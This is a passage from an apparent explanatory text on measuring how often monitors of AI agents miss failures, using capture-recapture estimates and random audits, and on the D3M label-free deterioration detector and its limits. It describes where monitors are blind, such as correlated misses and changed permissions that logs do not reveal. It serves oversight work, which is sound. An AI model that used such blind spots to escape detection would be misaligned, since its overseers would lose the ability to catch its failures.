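Monitors tend to miss the same cases, so the Lincoln–Petersen figure is best treated as a minimum for the number of failures. The estimate is more accurate if the second monitor uses different evidence, such as network traffic instead of the agent's log. A random audit works like a second monitor that is guaranteed to select cases independently of the first, so it can correct the estimate when another language model often can't.

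### Detecting deterioration without labels

Audits take time, so it would help to know when a monitor has started to perform worse. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose D3M, a method for detecting this without new outcomes.

D3M trains a model whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case. Before deployment, it draws many sets of predictions for each of many batches of familiar data. For each batch, it records the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the model's normal output. After deployment, it calculates the same figure for a batch of new cases and, if the result is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches, warns that the model has probably deteriorated. The reasoning is that the training data leave less room for disagreement about familiar cases than about unfamiliar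 ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on data where they knew performance had dropped. With batches of 50 cases, it detected the drop 99% of the time on tissue images from new hospitals, 74% of the time on a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, and 69% of the time on heart-disease records. The heart-disease figure varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. On hospital records from later years, where the model's performance had hardly changed, D3M raised few false alarms.

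D3M's main guarantee assumes that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. This assumption could fail for AI agents. If a customer withdraws permission for a previously harmless command, running it becomes a violation, but the logs look the same and the model's predictions agree as much as before. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that in some cases of real deterioration, D3M has little power to detect it no matter how many new cases it receives. Methods that look only at inputs can miss failures in practice. When Singh's share-price model ranked shares almost backwards, a check for changes in the input data found nothing wrong, but a check that used the outcomes found a problem.

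D3M also indicates only whether performance has changed. The monitor that catches 36% of failing days may have caught 36% since its first day in use, in which case nothing has deteriorated and D3M should give no warning. A warning is a good reason to run more random audits for a few weeks, but the absence of a warning is no reason to stop them.
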